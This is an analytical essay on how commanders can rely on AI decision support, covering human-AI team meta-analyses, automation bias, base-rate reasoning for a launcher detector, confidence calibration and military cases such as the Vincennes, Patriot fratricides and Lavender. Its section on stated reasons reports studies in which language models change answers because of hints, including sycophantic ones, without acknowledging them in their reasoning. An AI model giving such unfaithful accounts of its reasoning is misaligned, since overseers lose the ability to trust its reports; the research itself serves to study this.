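The main baseline is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically summarizes 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect size, Hedges' g, expresses the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, so results measured on different scales can be combined. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

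On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The pairs beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection illustrates this, using the same design and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the pair 90%. By the formula above, the pair could beat the AI alone only if people corrected its errors at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they overrode its correct answers. They did so with the birds but not with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust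 the machine.

Losses were typical of decision tasks, in which people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27). Most military uses of decision support resemble these tasks. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but it was not statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

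Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies, and found much the same pattern as before. There had been some reason to expect better results from newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
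|---|---|---|
| Systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Experiments that measured AI alone | 106 | 54 |
| Pair compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and excluding eight unusual experiments shrinks it to −0.20. The newer result is therefore no better for human-AI pairs, and there is no firm evidence that it is worse. Only about one in eight of the newer experiments measured how the AI performed alone. The others can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI.

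Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the example of dividing the vehicles. They tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so this finding needs to be checked in further experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it are probably older than those now in use.

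In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, beat untrained people by about 19 percentage points on 1,886 items covering general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. They saw considerable room for people and AI to do better together than either could alone, but the methods they tried for combining judgements were, on average, little better than using the better single source. People with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose.

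The launcher figures show how both can happen. Suppose that with a new display the supervisor overrides only 1% of correct labels instead of 5%, but also corrects only 10% of the errors instead of 30%. The pair's accuracy rises from 88.5% to 90.1%, slightly better than the software alone, so the new display would look like a success in a trial that reported only accuracy. But the headquarters now hits 90 lorries instead of 70, and its score by the commander's values falls from 575 to 891 − (90 × 4) = 531.

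### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. It produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction even though other information contradicts it.

The psychologist Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator with 100 events that required a response. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. On six events the aid gave no warning, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students with only the instruments. On six others the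 aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) concluded that the gap between the groups should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 in the other group. The aid itself was right about 88% of the time, so the students added almost nothing to its accuracy, even though they had perfect instruments. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

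In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors. A prompt to "verify" beside each instruction had no significant effect either. Only the type of training made a difference, and it affected only how many wrong instructions people followed. A headquarters that puts two officers in front of the same screen may therefore reduce errors less than it expects.

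In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such errors mainly to attention. People doing several tasks at once give less attention to those a reliable machine already handles. This usually saves effort and does little harm until the machine fails. In their review, they found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, a stronger claim than Skitka's result supports.

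The commander at the farm could make an error of commission in several ways. He or she might never look at the bearing of the radio signal, might look at it and decide that the receiver must be faulty, or might read it without realizing that it points to the next field. A clearer display would help most with the first of these.

Reliability makes the problem worse. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The supervisor of a very accurate machine must meet a higher standard to be useful, but has less reason to stay alert because the machine has rarely been wrong.

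### Trusting it too little

Undue distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is the opposite error. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. People seem to forgive such mistakes more readily when a person makes them.

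Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied when people rely too much or too little on AI, using a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

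Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as distrust among people who know nothing about AI, too much trust among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot. But the curve counts changes towards both right and wrong advice, so the low figure at the end could also mean that well-informed people are stubborn. There is some evidence against this, because among participants who did badly during practice, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the far end of the curve describes few people.

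Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used the same task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They estimated that in the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the others 18.2%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested. This is encouraging because it suggests that some people adjust their trust to evidence about the system.

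Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training may be responsible but cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers who took part in 2025, whereas the public survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The task also lasted only a few minutes and put nobody in danger.

Rejecting a correct machine can be as deadly as following a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct output from the ship's combat system. They also report that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their distrust. This figure probably overstates the distrust. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and AI advice came in four of the nine conditions, so cadets received advice in about 524 easy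 trials (236 × 5 × 4/9). The reported figure is a share of 516 trials, which is nearly all of them. It therefore seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, so the extent of the cadets' undue distrust remains unclear.

### Losing the skill to supervise

Even a well-trained supervisor may lose the skills needed to take over from a machine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to check the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and someone who only monitors gets little practice. Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, so taking over requires more skill than the routine work did.

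Bainbridge added that the first generation of supervisors can hide the problem, because they can still draw on their experience of doing the work by hand. Their successors lack that experience. The analyst who used to watch the farm all day may correct 30% of the launcher software's errors, while a successor may correct only 10%. A trial in the software's first year would measure only the first analyst's performance. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people step in so rarely.

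In medicine, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found such growths 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The drop appeared after only a few months, in doctors who had learned the work without AI. The study was not a randomised experiment, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of it.

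Comparable measurements for military staffs are lacking. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) fear a similar loss among planners who routinely leave their thinking to machines. They recommend that planners think about a problem before consulting AI, stop using it whenever they no longer understand their own plan, and see it fail during training.

### War games and Air Force trials

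These recommendations come partly from two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In the first, a team in a war game about the Pacific could consult Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked for a plan and received one that looked sound but ignored resource limits. The team noticed the flaw thirty minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the system, saying "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan.

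This looks like an error of commission by military staff who had the contrary evidence in front of them. Psychologists would also call it anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one hears. But teams anchor on human proposals too, and no team played the same game without the machine for comparison. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

In the other exercise, Army strategists on a training course advised on the American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than GPT-4o's first recommendation, so they had not simply adopted it. But the lead facilitator had to point out that neither they nor the model had considered Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. The exercise doesn't support Wilcox and Metcalf's inference that generative AI cannot, by design, reason about situations without precedent, since the students made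 the same omission and GPT-4o was already an old model. It is better evidence that a person and a machine can miss the same thing, so that neither corrects the other.

The US Air Force runs short trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which bring together serving personnel and software developers. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025 where participants built small programs to speed up decisions in fast-moving battles.

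The Air Force's battle-management team led the second trial that August. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people. According to the US Department of War, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and the software was about as accurate as people.

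That is about 300 solutions for each problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read them, and the commander at the farm has two minutes. The Department of War also mentions a case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid, and says that one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 90 of the 300 solutions would be invalid. A longer list helps only if a person or another program can find a good option in it, which the number of options doesn't measure. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the Air Force's enthusiastic press release with a more measured account by another official at a conference a few days later. Hallucinations are outputs that a system has made up.

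The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third trial, machines took less than a minute to produce courses of action that allowed for risk, fuel, timing and routes. Of those from the best systems, 97% were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard. This compares the best machines with typical people, and the Air Force was assessing a programme it wants to succeed. The results also depend heavily on who judged the plans and whether they knew which ones came from a machine.

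Although the trials are named after human-machine teaming, these figures compare machines with people and include no score for the two together. They may show that software drafts plans faster and better than staff officers do, which would be a good reason to use it, but they do not show what an officer adds by choosing among the drafts or how long a careful choice takes. Officers may well be better at judging plans than at writing them. But if the 97% figure holds, an officer who wrongly rejected 2% of the valid plans would have to catch about 65% of the invalid ones to improve on the software. The officer would also have to do this quickly enough to keep the time the software had saved.

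## How can a commander know when to rely on a machine's output?

A commander improves on a machine only by overriding its errors more readily than its correct answers, so the commander needs grounds for believing one report and doubting another. Philosophers call these grounds justification. A belief can be justified but false, or true only by luck, so a strike that hits a real launcher doesn't prove that the commander was justified in believing the software.

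### Instruments, witnesses and reasons

A commander might trust a machine the way a pilot trusts an altimeter, because of its good record. The commander might also trust it the way a detective trusts a witness who was in a position to see and has no motive to lie, or the way a student trusts a theorem after following the proof. Opacity, the difficulty of seeing how the machine reaches its output, affects each kind of trust differently.

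Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, treats algorithms much as the pilot treats the altimeter. On his view, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm. C. Anthony Pfaff (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data*, lists four kinds: tests of the model's correctness, its robustness in varied circumstances, its record of success and failure, and expert judgement of its assumptions.

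Opacity therefore does little direct damage to trust in an instrument, but it can keep users from foreseeing errors. A pilot who knows that an altimeter works from air pressure knows to reset it when the weather changes, but the users of an opaque detector may not know which changes affect its accuracy.

Trust in a witness has other conditions. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes two from the philosophy of testimony: competence, and responsiveness to the needs of the person who depends on the source. It also draws on Edward Craig's idea that a good informant gives a detectable sign of whether to rely on what they say. A scout who reports "a launcher, but I only saw it for a second" meets all three conditions. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a related distinction between informants, whose word people engage with, and mere sources of information such as thermometers.

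Commanders can question a language model about its report, as they would question a scout. They can't directly observe the reasoning of either, but they know roughly what a scout can see, and they can punish a scout for lying. They don't have these checks on a language model, and its answers help only if they describe what actually produced the report.

Opacity does most damage to trust based on understanding the reasons for an output. Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, analyse opacity in terms of access and surveyability, meaning whether people can inspect the steps of a process and whether they can grasp them. People can survey a process without following every detail. Someone who understands a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, can treat it as a single step and accept its result. An engineer who has all the launcher software's weights has access to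 every multiplication but can't grasp millions of them, and the network isn't divided into parts that the engineer could check once and then rely on.

Understanding a machine's steps isn't enough to justify relying on its output. Durán argues that transparency would seem to justify believing an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals or non-criminals, whereas reliabilism would show that the algorithm is unreliable. Similarly, a commander could follow every step a detector takes from "long body, parked by a barn" to "launcher", even though the inference is bad. The detector's track record is a better guide, provided it measures the right thing.

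### What a flag is worth

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass along the commander's stretch of front in a month, and 20 of them are launchers. The software detects 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. A second check, whose errors are independent of the software's, identifies 90% of the launchers it is applied to and mistakes 5% of the other vehicles for launchers.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Share that are launchers |
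|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| After the software | 19 | about 200 | 8.7% |
| After the second check | about 17 | about 10 | 63% |

The software classifies 98% of all vehicles correctly, so it easily meets Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm. Yet more than nine in ten of its flags are false, because there are so many lorries that the 2% it misclassifies far outnumber the launchers. A process is reliable only relative to some class of cases, and someone has to choose the class. Critics of reliabilism call this the generality problem. The commander needs to know how often the software is right about the vehicles it flags on this front.

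Trained people often miss this. In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Almost half answered 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, and only 11 of the 60 gave it.

Odds make the effect of each check easier to follow. Before any check, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The software is 47.5 times as likely to flag a launcher as another vehicle (95 ÷ 2), which raises the odds to 47.5 to 499, or about 0.095 to 1. The second check is 18 times as likely to pass a launcher as another vehicle (90 ÷ 5), which raises the odds to about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%.

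That is still below the commander's 80% cut-off for a strike (odds of 4 to 1). A second check that catches 90% of launchers would raise the probability to 80% only if it wrongly passed at most about 2.1% of other vehicles.

How far a commander can rely on the software's flags also depends on what the enemy is doing. If a rocket brigade arrives and 200 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the same software's flags are right 49% of the time instead of 8.7%. The commander therefore needs intelligence about the front to estimate how common launchers are, because a single picture can't show this.

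### Independent checks

Multiplying the odds by 18 is correct only if the second check is no more likely to mistake a lorry for a launcher when the software has already done so. A radio receiver comes close to meeting this condition, since the shape of a vehicle doesn't affect the bearing of a signal. An analyst who looks at the same drone picture doesn't meet it, because the lorries that the software flags are mostly those that resemble launchers, and they may well look like launchers to the analyst too. If the analyst mistakes 5% of all lorries for launchers but 60% of the flagged ones, about 120 lorries remain alongside the 17 launchers. The share of launchers rises only from 8.7% to 12.5%, although the commander hears that a person has confirmed every vehicle.

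The opinion piece from Stanford FSI argues that oversight may be illusory if people rely on the same inputs as the machine. It is not necessarily illusory, because people also bring their own knowledge. An analyst who knows about market days, for example, has information that isn't in the picture. People and networks will also make some different errors, since networks often rely on texture where people rely on shape.

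A headquarters can measure how much the analyst adds. It should test the analyst on a mix of real launchers and lorries that the software has wrongly flagged, with the labels hidden. A test on ordinary traffic would give the misleadingly reassuring figure of 5%. In daily work, analysts should record their own view before they see the label, since automation bias would otherwise draw them towards it.

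A second AI model may not be independent either. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one large set of results. A commander can also count the same evidence twice. If the software already used the radio signal to reach its label, calling the radio section to confirm the signal adds little.

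### Confidence scores

Many systems attach a confidence score to each report. The score is useful if the system is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often its reports are correct. Of 100 reports marked "90% launcher", about 90 should be correct. A commander could then apply the 80% cut-off directly to the score.

Chuan Guo and colleagues (2017) found that modern image networks were often overconfident, and that a simple correction removed much of this error. A network produces a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. If "launcher" scores 4 and "other vehicle" scores 0, the standard formula gives 98% for "launcher". Dividing both scores by 2 gives 88%. Engineers choose the divisor that best matches confidence to accuracy on labelled examples the network hasn't trained on. The correction makes the probabilities more accurate, but it doesn't make the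 network better at recognising launchers, because it never changes which option scores highest.

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If 0.2% of the vehicles on this front are launchers, a system that gives every vehicle a 0.2% chance of being one is right on average but doesn't help the commander distinguish launchers from other vehicles. A system can also be well calibrated across all vehicles but poorly calibrated for those parked beside buildings.

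The most serious problem comes from the base rate. Because real launchers are rare, engineers often test a detector on a set with as many launchers as other vehicles. In such a set, 95 of every 97 flags would be correct, and a score of 98% would be well calibrated. On this front, the same flag has only an 8.7% chance of being correct, so the score on the screen is more than ten times too high even though the software has not malfunctioned.

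### When the enemy or the ground changes

These figures hold only if the detector works as well at the front as it did in testing. A detector trained on summer pictures of open fields may have to work in snow or among orchards. If it then caught only 60% of launchers and wrongly flagged 10% of other vehicles, it would produce 1,010 flags in a month, and 12 of them (1.2%) would be launchers.

The confidence scores might give no warning of this. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested several methods for estimating a network's uncertainty on data that differed more and more from the training data. All the methods became less trustworthy as the difference grew, and good calibration on familiar data didn't usually carry over to unfamiliar data.

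An enemy also changes conditions on purpose. It might add 100 decoys to the original 10,000 vehicles, realistic enough that the software flags 90 of them. If the second check relies on appearance, it would pass 81 of those 90, and launchers would fall from 63% to 16% of the vehicles that pass both checks. The two checks fail together because the enemy built the decoys to deceive anyone who judges by appearance. A radio receiver would still help, unless the decoys transmit.

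Pfaff suggests tracking how often a model's inputs go beyond its training data. This should catch a change of season more easily than a good decoy, which looks like the launchers in the training pictures. The headquarters also needs a record from its own front of how often flagged vehicles turn out to be launchers, and that record grows slowly. If patrols checked 50 flagged vehicles and found four launchers, the observed share would be 8%, but the true share could plausibly be between about 3% and 19%.

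### Stated reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If this text showed what produced the answer, a commander could examine it the way they would examine an argument.

Researchers test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In an earlier test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the method to 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint affected the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage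 points apart.

When the hint played on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with people, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. A commander who types "this looks like a launcher to me, please confirm" is giving this kind of hint, and may receive a careful argument about wheelbases that doesn't mention the commander's suggestion. Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. The final answers may instead leave out the hint because they are short, but in either case a commander who reads only the final answer will miss an acknowledgement that appears only in the reasoning.

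Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much single steps of reasoning affect a model's answer. They took a model's written solution to a mathematics problem, restarted the model 50 times from each step, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If the count jumps after a step, that step mattered. In one geometry problem, the model remarked at two points that it might have made an error. A reader could not have told the two remarks apart by their wording, but the first had no effect, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

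Other language models that read the solutions also had trouble finding the steps that mattered. Training a model for this task helped considerably with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. Du and colleagues found that letting the smallest model think at length raised, from 24% to 61%, the share of solutions that were on course for the right answer from the first step. Often, then, no single step was decisive, though the reasoning still contributed, since each restarted run reasoned its way to the answer. The models were small and the tasks were mathematical, so the results may not hold for a large model that writes intelligence reports.

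The written reasoning seems to matter more when the task is hard. Du and colleagues found at least one step that mattered in nearly every solution to the hardest problems, but in fewer solutions to easy ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty. It tests this role by inserting an error into the reasoning and checking whether the rest follows it.

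A headquarters could run similar tests before it relies on a model. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several, such as asking for the answer without the reasoning, rewording the reasoning, or replacing it with meaningless filler. At the farm, the staff could change the bearing of the signal in the model's reasoning. If the conclusion stayed the same, it probably did not depend on the bearing.

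People also give false accounts of their choices, as the shoppers did with the stockings. The model's account is easier to test, because testers can rerun the model 50 times with one sentence changed, which they can't do with an intelligence officer. Until someone has tested it, an error in the model's reasoning, such as placing the signal at the farm, is a good reason to doubt the report, but finding no errors is only a weak reason to believe it.

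### Pfaff's three kinds of fit

A record of accuracy requires cases in which someone later found out the truth. In the short commentary *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies vehicles, but not for software that proposes plans or infers an enemy's intentions. He borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, such as the type of a vehicle, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, such as what the enemy intends, which data alone cannot settle. The outcome of a plan may not show how good the plan was, since a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a chance correlation.

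Pfaff therefore proposes judging how well the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures fits its environment. His main example is a group of armoured vehicles that software flags as odd because they are too dispersed for defence and too irregular for attack. The staff suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defence. They search for radio signals and supply traffic that would support either idea, and the software updates its analysis as reports arrive. Philosophers call this abduction, which means reasoning from a surprising fact to the most plausible explanation available.

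*Representational fit* is how well the arrangement detects the relevant facts and presents them accurately and intelligibly, without using too many resources. A map that shows the vehicle, the signal and the gap between them has better representational fit than the bare label "launcher". One objection is that the accuracy part of fit is just reliability under another name, since a map's accuracy can only be checked against what was really there. Intelligibility is different from reliability, but a tidy map can give the staff a sense of understanding even when it is wrong. Some of the measures also need adjusting. Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right (8.7% here) with the share of launchers found (95%). The launcher software would score 0.16 out of 1, but F1 weights the two shares equally even though they matter unequally to the commander.

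*Inferential fit* is about the quality of explanations. For the scattered vehicles, the staff would list the feint, the screen and the possibility that nothing unusual is happening, then score how well each explains the evidence, agrees with what they already know, and helps them to act. But an enemy trying to deceive them will supply evidence for a plausible and coherent story. In 1944, dummy equipment and false radio traffic persuaded German commanders that the main Allied landing would come at the Pas-de-Calais, a sensible place for it. Language models are also good at writing coherent explanations, so a high score may reflect good prose. Pfaff concedes that the score for guiding action is partly subjective, because it depends on how much risk the commander accepts.

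*Output and adaptive fit* concern whether decisions turn out well and whether their results are used to improve the arrangement. After each strike, the staff would record what the vehicle turned out to be, score every measure again and track the trend. But this feedback is one-sided, because a headquarters learns more about the vehicles it strikes than about those it lets pass. Pfaff accepts that a full assessment has to wait until after the event, and that nobody may ever know whether the fit is right. But he argues that the fit only has to be good enough, which he defines as better than the competitors'.

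That standard leaves out harm to people like the farmer, since a force can adapt faster than its enemy while killing many people who belong to neither side. Pfaff compares a military force to a predator, which doesn't have to catch all the prey it chases, but this comparison doesn't account for attacks on the wrong target. He says elsewhere that systems should encode legal and ethical limits, and the scores could include them.

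Pfaff gives no weights or pass marks for these measures and reports no trial of them, so they are closer to a checklist than to a test. But they rightly cover how analysts use the software, because testing the software alone would not show whether analysts see the picture or the label first.

### Can a machine help with orientation?

James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that AI can't reliably complement people in orientation, the interpretive step of the decision loop, let alone replace them. He starts from Boyd's claim that orientation shapes the other steps, including what people notice. Orientation draws on culture, experience and the developing situation. It is hard to reproduce from data in war because the enemy reacts, small causes can have large effects, and events seldom repeat. Machine learning finds patterns in past cases,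 so Johnson expects it to do worst where cases are few, as in nuclear war, or where someone has manipulated the data. People in a new situation can reason by abduction and reflect on their own thinking.

Johnson also doubts that armed forces can confine machines to prediction and leave judgement to people. Stress, habit and competition with rivals make that division harder to maintain, and a tactical decision can have strategic effects. He concludes that the spread of AI makes human involvement more important at every level.

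Parts of this argument are out of date. Johnson wrote a few months before ChatGPT was released and describes algorithms as "static, pre-defined, and isolated", but current language models can read the same day's reports and suggest several explanations for an odd formation. The lack of past cases is also a problem for humans, since no living commander has fought a nuclear war.

The best reply is that a machine can assist human orientation without having an orientation of its own. In Pfaff's example, the software detects the odd formation and searches old reports for precedents, while the staff propose explanations and decide what the pattern means for the operation. People under pressure tend to adopt the first explanation that fits, so a machine that lists two more could help even without understanding them. Pfaff agrees with Johnson that machines can't replicate human abduction. He also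 warns that AI can distort orientation if the model is brittle, the data are biased, or the staff treat a probability as a certainty.

Scholars still disagree about whether people can orient themselves once a machine has chosen what they see. Johnson cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system that selects information without disclosing what it left out has power over people's "cognitive intake". Pfaff's reply is weakest on this point, because his staff can consider only the anomalies that the software flags or that they find themselves. A machine's list of explanations can also have the same gap as the staff's, as with Taiwan in the War College exercise.

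## What do military operations show about who decides?

Real operations give some idea of what happens when people make decisions using a machine that has already filtered what they see, and four cases are known in enough detail to compare. Two involve automated air defence before modern AI, and official inquiries into both published their main findings. The other two are Israel's reported use of a system called Lavender in Gaza and the American war with Iran in 2026. Most public information about these two comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

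### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when its Aegis combat system detected an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code.

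The crew instead told the captain, William Rogers, that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship and gaining speed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that one operator had reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to listen at the airport. The crew seem to have interpreted later readings to fit their belief that the aircraft was a fighter, which Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment". The large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, which an operator had to read from a small display and call out. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first considered the aircraft a possible threat.

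Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Kahn and colleagues count this as a case of people rejecting a correct machine, which suggests the crew saw the right data and disbelieved it. But Gary Klein discusses another explanation in *Sources of Power* (1998). The airliner's track number had changed, and its old number now belonged to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. If that happened, the system's design contributed to the error even though its measurements were correct.

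A nearby frigate, USS Sides, also tracked the airliner. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it was sending out no fighter radar signals and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading for him. The two captains' different decisions therefore depended more on their situations and their crews' reports than on what the sensors had measured.

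### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it to the crew as one coming towards them. The Tornado did not answer the electronic challenge that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

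According to the British board of inquiry, the classification rules were too broad for the threat from Iraq, and the crew had trained to recognise threats in general but not false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew couldn't easily check with headquarters. The board thought if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person approved the attack, but the only evidence that the aircraft was hostile came from the machine and from the Tornado's silence.

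In the second case, on 2 April, it is harder to find anyone who chose to fire. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). A Patriot unit's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

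The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, which leaves little time to think. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, even a rare misclassification was likely to involve a friendly aircraft, for the same reason that most of the objects the launcher software flagged were lorries. The automation killed three allied airmen, but it probably also saved lives, since the board credited Patriot with success against the nine missiles.

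### Lavender in Gaza

The main account of Lavender is an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the target was a man. According to the officers, the army approved Lavender's widespread use after a check of several hundred names found that it was right about 90% of the time.

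The Israeli army denied to the *Guardian* that it used an AI system that identified militants or tried to predict whether someone was one. It said the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the requirements of international law.

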